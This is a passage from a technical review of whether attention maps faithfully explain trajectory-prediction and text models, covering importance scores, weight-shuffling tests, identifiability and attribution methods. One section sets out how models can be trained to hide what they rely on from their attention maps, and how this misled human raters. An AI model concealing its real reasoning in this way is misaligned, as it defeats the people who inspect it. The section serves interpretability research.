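Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025), in *TPK*, used a hand-built measure of importance called DG-SFM. It extends the social force model, an older simulation of pedestrians in which each person has a zone of personal space that repels others. In DG-SFM, the zone is egg-shaped and stretches in the direction of motion. Write $V(r;\, r_j, v_j)$ for the strength, at point $r$, of the zone around an agent with position $r_j$ and velocity $v_j$. The importance of neighbour $j$ to target $i$ has two parts:

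$$\beta^A_{ij} = V(r_j;\, r_i, v_i), \qquad \beta^B_{ij} = V(r_i^*;\, r_j^*, v_j) - V(r_i;\, r_j, v_j),$$

where the stars mark positions one second later if both agents keep their present velocities. The first part is high when the neighbour is in the target's space. The second is high when the target is moving further into the neighbour's. A weighted sum of the two, followed by a softmax, gives the final scores $\beta_{ij}$. A car approaching quickly from behind scores highly, and a parked car behind the target scores close to zero.

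Baden (2024) explains in *Prior Knowledge Integration for Feasible and Interpretable Trajectory Prediction*, the thesis behind TPK, that the researchers tuned the constants by hand, using intuition about which agents matter. The standard is therefore their own judgement expressed as a formula, and they didn't compare it with drivers' ratings.

Baden and colleagues added an attention layer over neighbours to HPTR, the transformer whose forecasts often left the road when researchers bent it. They tried two ways of building importance scores into this layer. One multiplies the network's weights $\alpha_{ij}$ by the scores and rescales the products to sum to one:

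$$\alpha^{\text{cmb}}_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}\,\beta_{ij}}{\sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,\beta_{ik}} .$$

If the network's weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the combined weights are 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29. A neighbour with a score near zero gets almost no weight, whatever the network has learned.

The other method uses a gate $\sigma_{ij}$, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each neighbour:

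$$\alpha^{\text{cmb}}_{ij} = \sigma_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij} + (1-\sigma_{ij})\,\beta_{ij} .$$

The layer then rescales the results to sum to one. With a gate of 1, the formula would have no effect on the combined weights, so Baden and colleagues added a training loss that penalises differences between those weights and the scores.

They then measured the average gap between attention and importance in each scene,

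$$\Delta\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \lvert \alpha_{ij} - \beta_{ij}\rvert ,$$

where $n$ is the number of neighbours, and correlated it with the error of the best of six forecasts (minADE) across the 25,000 validation scenes of Argoverse 2. SKGACN in the table is an older importance formula designed for pedestrians.

| How the network uses the formula | Importance formula | Correlation between gap and error |
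|---|---|---|
| Not at all | SKGACN | 0.03 |
| Not at all | DG-SFM | 0.13 |
| Multiplication | SKGACN | 0.14 |
| Gate and loss | SKGACN | 0.22 |
| Gate and loss | DG-SFM | 0.23 |
| Gate and loss | Distance only | −0.13 |

These correlations are weak, as Baden acknowledges in the thesis. A correlation of 0.23 means a straight-line relationship with the gap accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in error. In the final model, which also restricts forecasts to physically possible motion, the correlation was 0.12, or about 1.4 percent of the variation. The p-values are very small mainly because there are 25,000 scenes. With that many, even a correlation of 0.05 would have a p-value below one in a trillion.

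Some choices in the analysis make the figures harder to interpret. Where the network used a formula, Baden and colleagues chose whichever of its own weights or the combined weights correlated more strongly with error, which pushes the figures up. They also dismiss the result for distance as not meaningful, although its correlation of −0.13 is as strong as the 0.13 they treat as evidence for DG-SFM.

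The gap may depend partly on the number of neighbours. Two sets of weights with no overlap have a total difference of 2, so if $n$ counts only the agents present, the average gap is 1 with two neighbours but 0.1 with twenty. Half the total difference, the measure $D$ suggested earlier for comparing attention with simple rules, avoids this problem.

### From agreement to explanation

The reasoning that leads from such scores to an explanation has four steps:

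1. The outside standard identifies what matters in the scene.
2. The network's attention agrees with the standard.
3. If attention falls on what matters, the forecast depends on it.
4. The attention map therefore explains the forecast.

The studies mostly measure how well attention maps agree with human gaze, labels or judgement. Agreement better than simple baselines can achieve is good evidence that the maps are plausible, but separate evidence is needed to show that the forecast uses what the maps highlight.

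Agreement with human gaze, labels or judgement is especially weak evidence that attention explains a model's predictions when training rewards that agreement. An attention loss could make the weights match human gaze perfectly even if the decoder did not use the attention layer's output. High agreement would then show only that the training worked as intended.

An experiment in Baden's thesis bears on this possibility. Baden trained two networks with the SKGACN formula, then replaced the formula's scores with false ones. In the most severe test, Baden gave one randomly chosen neighbour a score of 1 and all the others 0. In the network that multiplies weights by scores, this forces all the attention onto that neighbour, but the network's average minADE rose only from 0.85 to 0.88 metres. In the network with a gate, random scores for all neighbours changed the error from 0.83 to 0.82 metres.

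Average accuracy therefore hardly depended on which neighbours the layer weighted, although individual paths may have changed more. Baden suggests that the network needs little information about neighbours in many scenes because the target drives straight ahead, and that the residual connection may let the network bypass most of the layer's output.

In language models too, human-like attention can have little influence on the output. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on completing abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B. Some attention heads concentrated on the odd one out, as people's gaze did. In one model with 5,120 heads, removing the 800 that did this most lowered accuracy from 71.5 to 63.5 percent, whereas removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50 percent. The task is very different from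 forecasting paths, but the result shows that resemblance to human gaze can be a poor guide to which parts of a network matter.

A predictor may also be right to use cues that people ignore. Suppose a driver watches the car in front, while the network has learned that braking by the car two ahead is an earlier sign of slowing traffic. A faithful attention map would highlight the more distant car and match the driver's gaze poorly. Training the attention to match the driver's gaze could make the forecasts worse. It could also make the map misleading if information about the distant car still reached the output by a path that bypasses the attention.

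Some researchers therefore use the model's own output as the standard. *End-to-End Visual Autonomous Parking via Control-Aided Attention* (2025) describes a parking system whose attention learns to match how strongly each location affects the control commands. This target is closer to faithfulness than gaze is, but the finished map still only predicts influence and needs checking. Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues (2022) consider human labels of which agents matter costly and subjective, so in *Importance is in your attention* they test attention by removing agents instead.

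### The gap as an error warning

Baden and colleagues propose a use for attention maps that doesn't require them to be faithful. A car can't measure a forecast's error until the predicted period has passed, but it can immediately compute the gap between attention and importance. They suggest that a large gap could warn a safety driver that the forecast may be wrong. This is a fair reply to the objections above, since a warning can be useful even if nobody knows why it works.

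The gap's usefulness as a warning then depends on how well it predicts errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap and the error both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.23. If the system flags the 5 percent of scenes with the largest gaps, about 115 of every 1,000 flagged scenes will be among the worst 5 percent for error, compared with 50 if it flagged scenes at random. With the final model's correlation of 0.12, about 80 would be. More than nine in ten warnings would then be for forecasts outside the worst 5 percent, and the system would miss most of the worst forecasts.

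Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, show how to test such a warning properly. They remove scenes in order of warning score, highest first, and plot the average error of the scenes that remain. If the warning is good, this error falls much faster than it does when scenes are removed at random. For yes-or-no failures, such as predicting a left turn when the car goes straight, they also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success.

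Their own warning scores measure uncertainty, including how widely the forecasts of five separately trained networks differ. An attention gap should be compared with these scores, and with simpler ones such as the target's speed and the number of neighbours. Speed could explain the correlation instead, because fast vehicles tend to have larger errors in metres and DG-SFM also depends on speed. If the gap no longer predicted errors among scenes with similar speeds and numbers of neighbours, it would add nothing to those two measures.

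The researchers would need to choose the formula, the attention weights and the warning threshold before looking at the test scenes, and repeat the test in cities not in the training data. The gap would be worth using if it revealed errors that the uncertainty scores missed, with few enough false alarms for a safety driver to tolerate.

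## What experiments on text models showed, and whether it carries over

Agreement with gaze or labels doesn't show whether a network's output depends on its attention weights. A more direct test is to change the weights and see what happens to the output. Researchers began doing this systematically with text models in 2019, and the resulting dispute still influences arguments about attention maps.

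### Changing the weights of a trained network

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested networks that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. In their main design, a recurrent network processes the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. An attention layer computes a weighted sum of these vectors, and the final layer computes the answer from that sum alone.

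They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which shows how fast the output changes as the word's input changes. The other was the change in output after deleting the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

For film reviews, attention and gradients had an average $\tau$ of 0.37, which means they ordered just over two thirds of word pairs the same way, compared with half by chance. For posts about baseball or hockey, $\tau$ was only about 0.1. Deletion agreed with attention just as weakly, but generally agreed better with gradients. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, $\tau$ between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.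 Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the recurrent network, which mixes information between words before the attention layer weights them.

Next, they kept the trained network fixed and shuffled its attention weights 100 times for each text. In one negative film review, the word "waste" stood out on the attention map, and the network gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights typically changed this probability by 0.006. The change was also small for many other texts, even when one word had most of the weight.

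Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial weights, meaning weights as different as possible from the originals that change the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In the film review, the new weights highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the output was still 0.01. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the output, so highlighting either one is misleading.

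One exception was when the network predicted diabetes from a hospital record. Changing the attention weights then often changed the prediction, probably because a few words are almost enough to identify the disease.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, offer an explanation for the failures. If the vectors the layer adds up are nearly identical, any weights give nearly the same sum. They measured this similarity with conicity, the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all the vectors, which is 1 when every vector points the same way. Conicity was 0.69 for film reviews and 0.08 for random vectors. They also found that punctuation received 34 percent of the attention in Amazon product reviews, although it made up 10.5 percent of the text.

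### Removing weights and counting changed decisions

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked the narrower question of whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever information those vectors contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier still picked the same class out of five or ten.

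In networks that weight whole sentences, zeroing the highest weight changed the decision in only about 9 to 14 percent of texts, even though these texts typically had ten or fewer sentences. In most cases, it still had more effect than zeroing a random weight. The decision may have changed so rarely partly because texts repeat information. For example, a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

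Serrano and Smith then removed vectors one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision changed. Removing them in an order based on gradients often changed the decision after fewer removals. In every network that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In networks without such mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

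### Training a model to hide what it uses

These experiments changed weights after training. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, instead trained models to give low weights to words that they relied on. They added a penalty to the usual training loss,

$$R = -\lambda \ln\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Big),$$

where $I$ is the set of words that should appear unimportant and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 0.69 if half the weight falls on these words and 4.6 if 99 percent does.

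In one task, a recurrent model had to decide from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues chose the data so that gender was a useful clue. Accuracy was 96.4 percent with words such as "she" and "Mr" and 93.3 percent without them. These words normally received about half the attention. The penalty reduced their share to 0.08 percent, but accuracy stayed at 96.4 percent.

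Three graduate students then looked at attention maps for 50 predictions from each model. They thought gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions when they saw the ordinary maps, but none when they saw the manipulated ones. They rated the manipulated maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 versus 3.00 out of 4.

The gender information reached the models' predictions in two ways. On a related task, identifying a person's gender from a biography, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention weights on pronouns to zero after training. The recurrent model was still right more than 99 percent of the time, because it had copied the information into the vectors of other words. The accuracy of a simpler model without recurrence fell to about 50 percent. This model could not copy the information, so training had lengthened the pronouns' vectors, which offset their low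 weights.

Some models did not achieve both aims. On a sentiment task, the same penalty cut the recurrent model's accuracy from 76.9 to 60.6 percent, while BERT, a larger model based on the transformer, stayed at about 91 percent.

Models that output sequences, as trajectory predictors do, were no harder to manipulate. Pruthi and colleagues trained a network to reverse a list of symbols, a task where exactly one input determines each output. They reduced the attention weight on the correct symbol from 94 percent to 0.01 percent, and the network still got 99.8 percent of symbols right. The workaround differed between networks trained from different random starting points. In some, the weight fell one or two places away from the correct symbol. On a map of past positions, this would look like attention to a slightly earlier or later moment.

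Ordinary training has no such penalty, so these results don't show that ordinary attention maps are deceptive. But they are evidence that a low weight is a poor sign of low influence when a training loss acts directly on the weights, as Liu and colleagues' gaze loss does.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept that attention correlates weakly with other measures of importance. They reject Jain and Wallace's argument from adversarial weights because it searched for new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained network would produce them. They argue that a different explanation for the model would require a different model, with one set of parameters that works on every text. They also argue that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

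The search was also very likely to succeed. In a classifier with two classes, the final layer reduces everything to a single number. The average film review in their data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only that one number. This objection is weaker against the shuffling test, because the shuffles are random and not chosen to preserve the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The table gives F1 scores for two of them. An F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

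| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple, recurrent network's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
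| Simple, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The first two rows show whether the task needs attention. On sentences from film reviews, and on two news datasets not in the table, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and that changing the weights on such tasks can't settle whether attention explains a model's predictions.

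The lower rows come from a network that processes each word separately and has to use weights supplied from outside. This network performed better with the recurrent network's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the recurrent network's weights must contain information about which words are useful.

To measure how much attention weights vary without an adversary, Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight copies of the network from different random starting points. The copies had similar attention weights on sentences from film reviews. On records of patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between copies that very different adversarial weights were less surprising.

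Finally, they trained a whole network as an adversary. Its loss rewarded outputs close to the original network's and weights far from the original's:

$$L = \text{difference in outputs} - \lambda \times \text{difference in weights}.$$

The results partly confirmed the original criticism. For film reviews, one adversary reached a weight difference of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, with an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original model's. But when the simple network used this adversary's weights, its F1 fell to 0.700. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that a trained adversary's outputs had to differ more from the original model's than the separate searches for each text had suggested.

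Their test with the simple network is strong evidence that learned weights aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. It shows that the weights pick out words that help with the task, but not that the recurrent network's own output depends on those words. The adversary reached the same accuracy with very different weights, which suggests that a model can classify accurately without its output depending on the words that an ordinary map highlights.

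### Attempts to make attention more faithful

Several researchers responded by changing the networks. Mohankumar and colleagues added conicity to the training loss so that the vectors for different words would point in different directions. For film reviews, this reduced conicity from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.5 to 88.5 percent. Shuffling the attention weights then changed the output more. People preferred the new attention maps in 62 to 99 percent of samples, depending on the dataset, though this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

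Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, penalised the distance between each word's input vector $e_t$ and the vector $h_t$ that reaches the attention layer:

$$L_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - e_t\rVert^2 ,$$

where $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. On film reviews, shuffling the weights had lowered the F1 score by 13.4 points. With the penalty it lowered it by 43.3 points, and the score with unshuffled weights fell only from 88.3 to 87.1. But deeper networks were less sensitive to their weights. With three recurrent layers, shuffling cost the ordinary network 1.4 points and the penalised one 21.3.

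If shuffling a network's attention weights makes it fail, the network depends on those weights, but this doesn't prove that the word with the highest weight is the most influential. Tutek and Šnajder say that their changes are not enough to make attention a reliable explanation.

*Order in the Court* (2021) lists other proposals, including sparse attention, training on human guidance and accounting for the length of each vector. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) ask why anyone should improve attention as an explanation when other methods already measure the importance of inputs.

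### The debate in 2026

The disagreement has narrowed but not ended. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both original positions rested mainly on experiments. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested and says the earlier tests mostly used classifiers. It extends those tests to text-generating models, moving 16 to 24 percent of the attention and checking whether the models' behaviour changes as predicted.

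Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that attention maps are a source of hypotheses to test with interventions, which seems the most defensible position. They also warn that interventions can mislead when two parts of a network do the same job. Removing either part alone changes little, so both look unimportant until someone removes them together.

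Researchers still use attention weights as evidence without intervening on them. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) asked ten language models questions about false claims. All ten put more attention on the claim, on average, when they answered wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. The comparison accounts for claim length, but it can't show whether the extra attention caused the wrong answers.

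### When different weights give exactly the same result

Some of this carries over to trajectory predictors because it follows from arithmetic alone. Suppose three elements each have one feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. The attention weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give a weighted sum of 1. The rest of the model receives the same number in both cases, so the forecast is the same, even though one attention map highlights only the middle element and the other only the first and third.

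Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out when this must happen. Take $n$ elements whose value vectors $v_i$ have $d$ features each. Changing each weight $\alpha_i$ by $\delta_i$ leaves the sum the same, and keeps the total weight at one, if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i v_i = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i = 0 .$$

The first condition is $d$ equations, one per feature, and the second adds one more. With $n$ unknowns and $d+1$ equations that all equal zero, a nonzero solution must exist whenever

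$$n \ge d + 2 .$$

The new weights must also be nonnegative. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough multiple of the change is always allowed. In the example, $n = 3$ and $d = 1$, and the change is any multiple of $(1, -2, 1)$. Starting from $(0.2, 0.6, 0.2)$, one can add between $-0.2$ and $0.3$ times this change, and every result gives the sum 1.

If some attention weights are exactly zero, the original weights may be the only ones that give the same weighted sum. For example, if three features have the values 0, 1 and 2, only the weights (1, 0, 0) give a sum of 0.

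For a grid like ChauffeurNet's, with 2,500 image cells and 128 features per cell, the threshold is 130 cells. The grid is far above it, so the weights in an ordinary weighted sum can vary in at least $2500 - 129 = 2371$ independent directions without changing the sum. The result doesn't apply directly to the Attentional Bottleneck, which puts each weighted cell through a small network before adding, or to layers that rescale the cells without adding them.

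With five neighbours and 64 features each, by contrast, the number of neighbours is far below the threshold of 66, so the weights are usually unique. They are not unique if the neighbours' vectors happen to be related. For example, when two people walking side by side have the same vector, moving weight from one to the other does not change the sum. If their vectors are only similar, the sum changes slightly, which is the problem that conicity measures.

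The output can stay the same even if the weighted sum changes. If the final layer is linear and outputs $k$ numbers, the same argument shows that alternative weights exist whenever $n \ge k + 2$. A classifier with two classes computes one number, so three words are enough, and a review of 179 words leaves at least 177 free directions. A pedestrian path of twelve positions has 24 numbers, so the guarantee requires at least 26 elements. Real decoders aren't linear, but this suggests that adversarial weights should be much harder to find for a few neighbours than for a long text.

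#### What the alternatives mean for an explanation

Two sets of weights that give the same output for one scene can give different outputs when the scene changes. If the middle feature rises from 1 to 4 and the weights stay fixed, (0, 1, 0) gives a sum of 4 and (0.5, 0, 0.5) still gives 1. Because such alternatives exist, nobody can work out the weights from the output, but the actual weights may still accurately describe how the layer would respond to a change.

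*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds the stricter condition that alternative weights should count only if the network's own scoring step can produce them, which is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection. A network usually computes all its scores from one shared query, so it can't set each weight freely.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the sum, and call what remains effective attention. In BERT, this removed a peak of attention on the markers that separate sentences. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose weights stay positive and add up to one, which effective attention doesn't guarantee.

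But effective attention can rank an element first even if it contributed nothing to the output. In the small example, where the features are 0, 1 and 2, all attention weights that give a weighted sum of 1 have the effective attention (0, 0.2, 0.4). These include (0, 1, 0), which gives the last element zero weight. A map of effective attention over neighbours could therefore highlight someone to whom the layer gave no weight.

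### What "unchanged" means for a path

A classifier's decision either changes or doesn't, but a predicted path nearly always moves a little. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that tasks with many possible outputs would need a different threshold. For a path, the natural measure is the average distance between the original forecast $\hat{p}_t$ and the forecast with altered weights $\hat{p}'_t$:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - \hat{p}'_t\rVert ,$$

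where $T$ is now the number of predicted steps. This has the same form as the ADE, but the true path plays no part in it. That matters because a forecast can move without its error changing. If a pedestrian walks straight ahead and the forecast shifts from half a metre too far left to half a metre too far right, the ADE stays at 0.5 metres while $\Delta$ is 1 metre.

How small a shift must be to count as "unchanged" depends on the scene. Twenty centimetres can matter when a car passes a cyclist but hardly matters on an empty motorway. Reporting the full distribution of $\Delta$ and comparing it with the shift from removing a random neighbour would be more informative than using a single threshold. If a predictor samples its paths, both runs need the same random numbers, as in Prasad and colleagues' lane-change tests. If it outputs several candidate paths, researchers would need to match them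 between runs before measuring $\Delta$ and also report changes in their probabilities.

Text classifiers may also make attention look less influential than it would in a path predictor. A classifier converts its final score to a probability, which flattens out near 0 and 1. If the score rises from 5 to 7, the probability rises only from 0.993 to 0.999, which Jain and Wallace would count as unchanged. A path predictor outputs coordinates, which don't normally flatten out this way, so a similar change inside it could clearly change the predicted path.

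Whether the text results carry over also depends on the network's design. Many predictors encode each neighbour separately before weighting them, like the simple text models whose attention agreed better with other measures of importance. Transformers and recurrent summaries of the past mix their inputs, so they resemble the text models whose attention agreed poorly with those measures. In most trajectory predictors, the target's own history also reaches the decoder without passing through attention, a bypass that these text classifiers didn't have.

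### Which tests exist for trajectory predictors

Researchers have run versions of some of these tests on trajectory models, usually for other reasons.

| Test on text models | Closest test on a trajectory model |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | Capobianco and colleagues: plain average over a ship's past positions |
| Shuffled weights | Baden: random importance scores for neighbours |
| Removing highly weighted elements | Hazard and colleagues: removing agents from the scene |
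| Adversarial weights for one input | None found |
| Trained adversary or deceptive training | None found |
| Weights supplied to a simpler network | None found |

Capobianco and colleagues' ship model was almost as accurate with a plain average as with attention, so by Wiegreffe and Pinter's rule it is a poor case for treating attention as an explanation. *Probability Trajectory* (2021) reports a similar result for pedestrians, where adding an attention module didn't improve accuracy as expected.

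Baden's test with false scores comes closest to the shuffling test. The false scores hardly changed the average error, but Baden did not measure $\Delta$. Later tests on pedestrian models use noise and gates to examine whether neighbours matter at all.

The strongest evidence for attention as an explanation comes from Hazard and colleagues, whose model predicts a self-driving car's own path. They removed highly attended agents and found a strong positive correlation between the attention an agent received and how far the predicted path moved. Removing an agent is a more demanding test than zeroing its attention weight, because it also removes any information about the agent that bypasses the attention layer. So the negative results on text don't carry over to every trajectory model.

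*Curb Your Attention* (2024) describes a similar repair for a vehicle trajectory predictor. A second network estimates which agents influence one another. The predictor's attention layer uses the usual vectors for those agents and replaces the other agents' vectors with noise, which discourages the predictor from relying on them. Like the repairs for text models, this changes which information the network uses, and the resulting attention weights still need testing.

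No one seems to have published a search for adversarial attention weights in a trajectory predictor, or an attempt to train one so that its weights conceal its reliance on a neighbour, though such a test could easily have been missed in an appendix. The second would be simple to try by penalising attention weight on the nearest pedestrian during training, then checking whether the penalty changes accuracy or the effect of removing that pedestrian. If accuracy held up and removing the pedestrian still changed the predicted path, a safety assessor could not take a low weight as evidence that a pedestrian had no effect on the prediction.

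## Masking inputs and comparing attention with other attribution methods

The experiments on text models mostly changed attention weights inside the network. Driving researchers have more often changed the scene or compared the attention map with the results of another attribution method, which scores how much each input contributed to an output. The most direct attribution method is masking, which involves hiding part of the input and rerunning the model.

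### Attention as a list of candidates

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, used masking to check an attention map region by region. Their network uses a camera behind the windscreen to predict a car's steering angle rather than its path, but the same check would work on a trajectory predictor.

In the first stage, the network divides each video frame into a 10-by-20 grid and gives each cell a soft attention weight. Kim and Canny argue that attention has to pick out everything that might matter, because only later layers can determine what is there. Their example is a network that attends to trees and bushes in the parts of the picture where road signs usually stand.

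The second stage tests what the attention picked out:

1. Draw 500 random points over the frames, with more points where the attention weights are higher.
2. Group points that lie close together in the picture and in time, and draw an outline around each group.
3. Set every pixel inside one outline to zero and run the network again.
4. Keep the region on the map if the prediction gets worse, and delete it if not.

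The data came from three collections of driving video totaling about 16 hours and 1.2 million frames. In the two collections for which this result is reported, 62 and 58 percent of the attended regions had no effect. Adding the attention layer reduced accuracy little or not at all. On the first of these two collections, the average steering error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on a training setting, and 2.54 degrees without it.

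More than half of the regions the attention map highlighted were therefore false alarms. The exact share depends on how much worse a prediction had to become for a region to count, which Kim and Canny don't report. They also trained the network with a penalty that spreads its attention more widely, which probably produces more regions that don't affect the prediction.

The procedure can remove false alarms, but it can't find important inputs that attention missed. If the network relies on a cyclist with a low attention weight, the cyclist may never be selected for masking. Masking a random sample of low-weight regions too would show how often this happens. Attention is still useful because it reduces the number of runs needed for testing. Masking all 200 cells one at a time would take 200 extra runs per frame, while masking a few attended regions takes only a few.

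### Why a weight is not a contribution

False alarms can occur because an element's contribution depends on the length of its vector as well as its weight. A neighbour with a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 40 contributes more than twice as much as one with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 1.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both factors, the attention weight and the vector length, in BERT. The lengths typically varied by about 22 percent around their average, but in one attention head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The effect was clearest for the marker that separates passages of text. It often gets a very large weight, but its vector tends to be short when the weight is large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributes little. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06).

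The same calculation would be worthwhile for trajectory predictors with an empty slot that absorbs attention, such as the one by Vivekanandan and colleagues, where the slot gets about half the weight. If the slot's vector is very short, it hardly affects the sum, and the neighbours' share of the result is much larger than their share of the weight.

A large contribution still doesn't guarantee a large influence on the forecast. Two neighbours' contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel, or a contribution can lie in a direction that doesn't affect the decoder's output. Multiplying each weight by the vector's length corrects the attention map for one layer, but it doesn't account for how later layers process the sum.

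### Tracing attention back through several layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights in a late transformer layer back to the original inputs, which earlier layers have mixed. First, average the heads in each layer $\ell$ to get one grid of weights, $\bar{A}_\ell$. Then mix it equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection. Finally, multiply the layers together:

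$$\hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1 .$$

Suppose a two-layer model attends over a target and two neighbours, A and B. In the first layer, A attends only to B, while B and the target attend only to themselves. After averaging with the identity matrix, A's slot is half A and half B. In the second layer, the target gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2, which become 0.4 and 0.1 after averaging. Rollout then gives A a share of $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ and B a share of $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.3$. A has the larger weight in the last layer, but rollout ranks B higher because half of what the target took from A's slot came from B.

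Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that determines whether the missing verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. The average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, they compared rollout and the raw weights with gradients instead. The correlation was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for the raw weights, so rollout doesn't always help much.

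The equal mix is a guess about how much information bypasses each layer. If the residual connection carries 90 percent in the example above, A's share is 0.072 and B's is 0.028, so A ranks first again. Rollout also uses only the weights, so it ignores vector length, as a single layer's map does, and it leaves out the processing between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the network's internal vectors change.

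Rollout also does not depend on which output is being explained. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes this for image classifiers, where the map is the same whichever class scores highest. If a trajectory predictor decodes six candidate paths from one encoded scene, rollout over that encoding would give the same map for all six, even if one path turns right and another goes straight.

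Abnar and Zuidema point out that rollout is biased towards the start of the sequence in networks where each position can attend only to earlier ones. If a predictor processes the past this way, rollout could make the oldest positions look more important than they are.

### Integrated gradients

Gradient-based attribution methods start from the output instead of the attention layer. A gradient accounts for every route through the network, including any that bypass attention, but it measures only the effect of small changes in the input. Suppose a predictor lowers a car's predicted speed by $F(x) = \min(x, 1)$ metres per second, where $x$ is the strength of a signal that a pedestrian is ahead. If $x = 4$, the gradient is zero because a small change in the signal has no effect, but removing the signal would raise the predicted speed by 1 metre per second.

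Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, as *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026) explains. For input $x_i$ with baseline $x'_i$, the score is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, da .$$

With a baseline of zero, the average gradient in the example is 0.25, and multiplying it by 4 gives a score of 1, which is the full effect of the signal. In general, the scores for all inputs add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline.

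Integrated gradients can also separate inputs that share an attention weight, because it scores each input individually. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) compares explanations for a transformer that predicts an engine's remaining useful life (RUL) from several sensors. The transformer's attention map has one weight per time step, so it "cannot pick a sensor, only a time". A temporal attention map for a vehicle likewise can't show whether position, speed or heading mattered at a given time step.

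Choosing the baseline is difficult for trajectories. For photographs, a common baseline is a black image. But if a trajectory predictor uses positions relative to the target agent, setting a neighbour's coordinates to zero puts the neighbour on top of the target. The averaging would then include scenes in which the neighbour closes in on the target, so the score would depend partly on how the network responds to a collision.

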